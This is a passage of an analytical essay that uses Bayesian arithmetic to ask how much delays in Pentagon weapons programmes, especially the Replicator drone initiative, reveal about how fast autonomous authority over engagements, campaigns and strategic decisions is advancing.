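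Many of these delays have nothing to do with machines making decisions. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker, in which a crew member steers the refuelling boom by remote camera, has waited another year for a redesigned boom and vision system. The latest Arleigh Burke destroyers are up to 55 months late, compared with 41 a year earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed refuelling aircraft, is less delayed, at two and a half years. Deliveries are an awkward measure of autonomy for the destroyers because the ships carry Aegis, which has had an automatic firing mode for decades. Shipyard delays keep new hulls out of the fleet, but they don't change what Aegis may do on the ships already at sea.

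The base rate, meaning how often an event happens across comparable cases, also limits how much a shortfall of unknown cause can tell anyone. Bayes' rule can be written as

probability of "slow" after a shortfall = prior × (chance of a shortfall if slow) ÷ (overall chance of a shortfall)

where the prior is the probability before the evidence. The chance of a shortfall if authority is advancing slowly can't exceed 1. With a prior of 50 per cent and an overall chance of 80 per cent, the result can't exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. Reaching even that would mean believing that every programme misses its target when authority is advancing slowly. If 95 per cent of programmes ran late, the ceiling would be about 53 per cent. The illustrative inputs above put the overall chance of a shortfall at 77.5 per cent, close to GAO's share.

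Replicator may not be comparable to a submarine programme, because small drones are much simpler than submarines and some of Replicator's were already in production when Hicks chose them. A miss would then be more surprising and more informative.

The middle tier of acquisition is a better comparison because it is a Pentagon route meant to deliver prototypes or finished weapons within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies. Eight of those 18 appear to still be on the route, and the technology in seven of them remains immature. They include a hypersonic cruise missile and an infrared sensor for satellites. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," Shelby Oakley, who led GAO's work, said in Military Times. Replicator also combined new technology with a short timetable, which often leads to delays.

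Not every program is delayed. The F-15EX, a crewed fighter based on an existing export model, entered the fast procurement route with mature technology and moved to full production within five years. Nobody took its quick progress as evidence for or against a trend toward autonomy.

Even a delay blamed on software may have nothing to do with autonomy. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. That system does not choose targets. So when a drone programme is delayed by software, the 71 per cent in the example applies only if the late software lets the drone act without a person, and not if it, say, links the drone to a radio network.

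The base rate of shortfalls could fall. The services began rewriting their rules for new weapons in 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found that their plans adopted some good practices but left out others, such as developing weapons in quick, repeated cycles. If the reforms worked and most weapons arrived on time, a missed target would be more informative.

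### Counting early deliveries as well

Fairness and arithmetic both require anyone who counts a late delivery against upward creep to count an early one in its favour. The possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely each is before the result is known, must average to the starting estimate. In the example, a 77.5 per cent chance of moving to 55 per cent and a 22.5 per cent chance of moving to 33 per cent average to 50 per cent. If both late and early deliveries made a reader more confident that authority was advancing slowly, the reader should have been more confident before seeing either.

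Because shortfalls are common, a full delivery should change the estimate more than a shortfall does. In the example, a full delivery lowers the probability of "slow" by 17 points, while a shortfall raises it by five. Under the sceptic's revised inputs, an on-time delivery would lower it further, to 27 per cent. So a sceptic who wants missed deadlines to count for more has to accept that successes will also count for more.

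By this test, the Air Force's early CCA contracts should count as evidence of creep. The test also applies within each category of cause. If the Pentagon delivered 340,000 hand-flown drones on time because it received the funding, that success would provide roughly as little evidence about authority as a failure caused by lack of funding.

The same standard applies to critics of autonomous weapons. Those who took Replicator's announcement as a sign of rapid change should have lost some confidence in that view when the drones didn't arrive on time, unless they concede that the announcement was weak evidence.

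### What outsiders can't measure

This reasoning assumes that a reader knows what happened, but much of Replicator's record is secret, including the exact count. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), which is also secret, examined whether some of the drones could meet the needs of US forces in the Pacific. The office dated it 2 September 2025, just after the deadline, and offers no redacted version. The Congressional Research Service lists whether Congress has enough information as one of the main issues with the programme.

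Secrecy does less damage to the finding that Replicator fell short, which several kinds of evidence support, than to any judgement about why. Suppose outsiders get the cause wrong one time in five, taking a money problem for a software problem or the reverse. The chance of hearing that software was to blame is then

- if slow: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.32
- if fast: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20

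With an error rate of one in five, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.6, and the probability of "slow" after such a report falls from 71 per cent to 62. That error rate doesn't seem pessimistic, because most public information about the causes of Replicator's shortfall comes from unnamed sources or from officials with a reputation to protect.

Officials have also moved the target. Hicks had promised to field several thousand systems. When the deadline arrived, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) described it as a deadline to "procure" that many, a standard that signed contracts might meet. It also reported that Allen thought the goal was on track when he left. Other officials spoke of "transitioning" the drones to the services, and Hegseth pointed to thousands more planned in the 2026 budget. By November, according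 to The Washington Times, Replicator's supporters were arguing that its more important mission was to change how the Pentagon buys.

A Belfer Center paper points out that the name "Replicator" implies two goals, a quantity of machines and a way of buying that others can repeat, so the second goal isn't simply an excuse made up afterwards. Still, if officials would have announced some kind of success whatever the factories delivered, their announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same goes for a verdict of failure from a critic who picks the strictest standard after seeing the results. Only Hicks's original promise, to have systems with units by August 2025, was public before anyone knew the outcome.

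Delivery can be a poor measure even when the count is public and complete. The Army's augmented-reality headset programme produced nearly 10,000 units that don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, according to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026). A table of deliveries would still count them as successes.

GAO's figures leave out classified programmes, which account for a substantial part of the services' spending, and programmes on the Pentagon's separate route for buying software. In March 2025 Hegseth made that the preferred route for all weapon software, so the best public record of delay increasingly omits the software that determines what the weapons can do.

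### From drones to campaigns and wars

In the example, "slow" and "fast" refer to authority over single engagements. Upward creep also concerns higher levels of authority, and the evidence gets weaker with each level above the engagement.

Imagine that drone software has clearly failed, and the probability that authority over engagements is advancing slowly has risen from 50 to 71 per cent. How much should that change an estimate for campaigns? It depends on how closely the two levels move together. Suppose authority over campaigns has a 55 per cent chance of advancing slowly if authority over engagements is, and a 45 per cent chance if it isn't. The new estimate for campaigns is

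0.71 × 0.55 + 0.29 × 0.45 ≈ 0.52

A 21-point change at the lower level becomes a two-point change at the level above. If the levels were tightly linked, with chances of 80 and 20 per cent, the estimate would rise to about 63 per cent. These numbers are also invented, and the disagreement is over which pair of chances is closer to the truth.

Drone shortfalls may be only loosely linked to the progress of AI at headquarters. A drone has to recognise a vehicle through smoke using a small chip while someone jams its radio. A planning program runs on large computers at a headquarters and ranks targets from records that analysts have often checked already. A failure of the drone's camera software is therefore almost no evidence about the planning program. Maven's rapid spread after Replicator's deadline shows that trouble with drones didn't stop headquarters from adopting AI.

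The best argument for a tighter link is that the same institution runs both the drones and the headquarters software. A drone that killed friendly troops might make generals suspicious of any software that recommends a target, and the Patriot deaths of 2003 did lead to calls for more human control. But a failure could also have the opposite effect. If drones can't coordinate among themselves, a commander who wants to use hundreds at once may rely more on headquarters software to assign their tasks, which would shift some authority to a higher level.

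Shortfalls are even weaker evidence about autonomy in strategic decisions. The number of drones in a brigade has no obvious bearing on whether a future president would let a machine share in a decision to use nuclear weapons. That change would depend on a few officials, a policy that a new administration can rewrite, and perhaps a single warning or planning system, so it would not show up in a delivery schedule.
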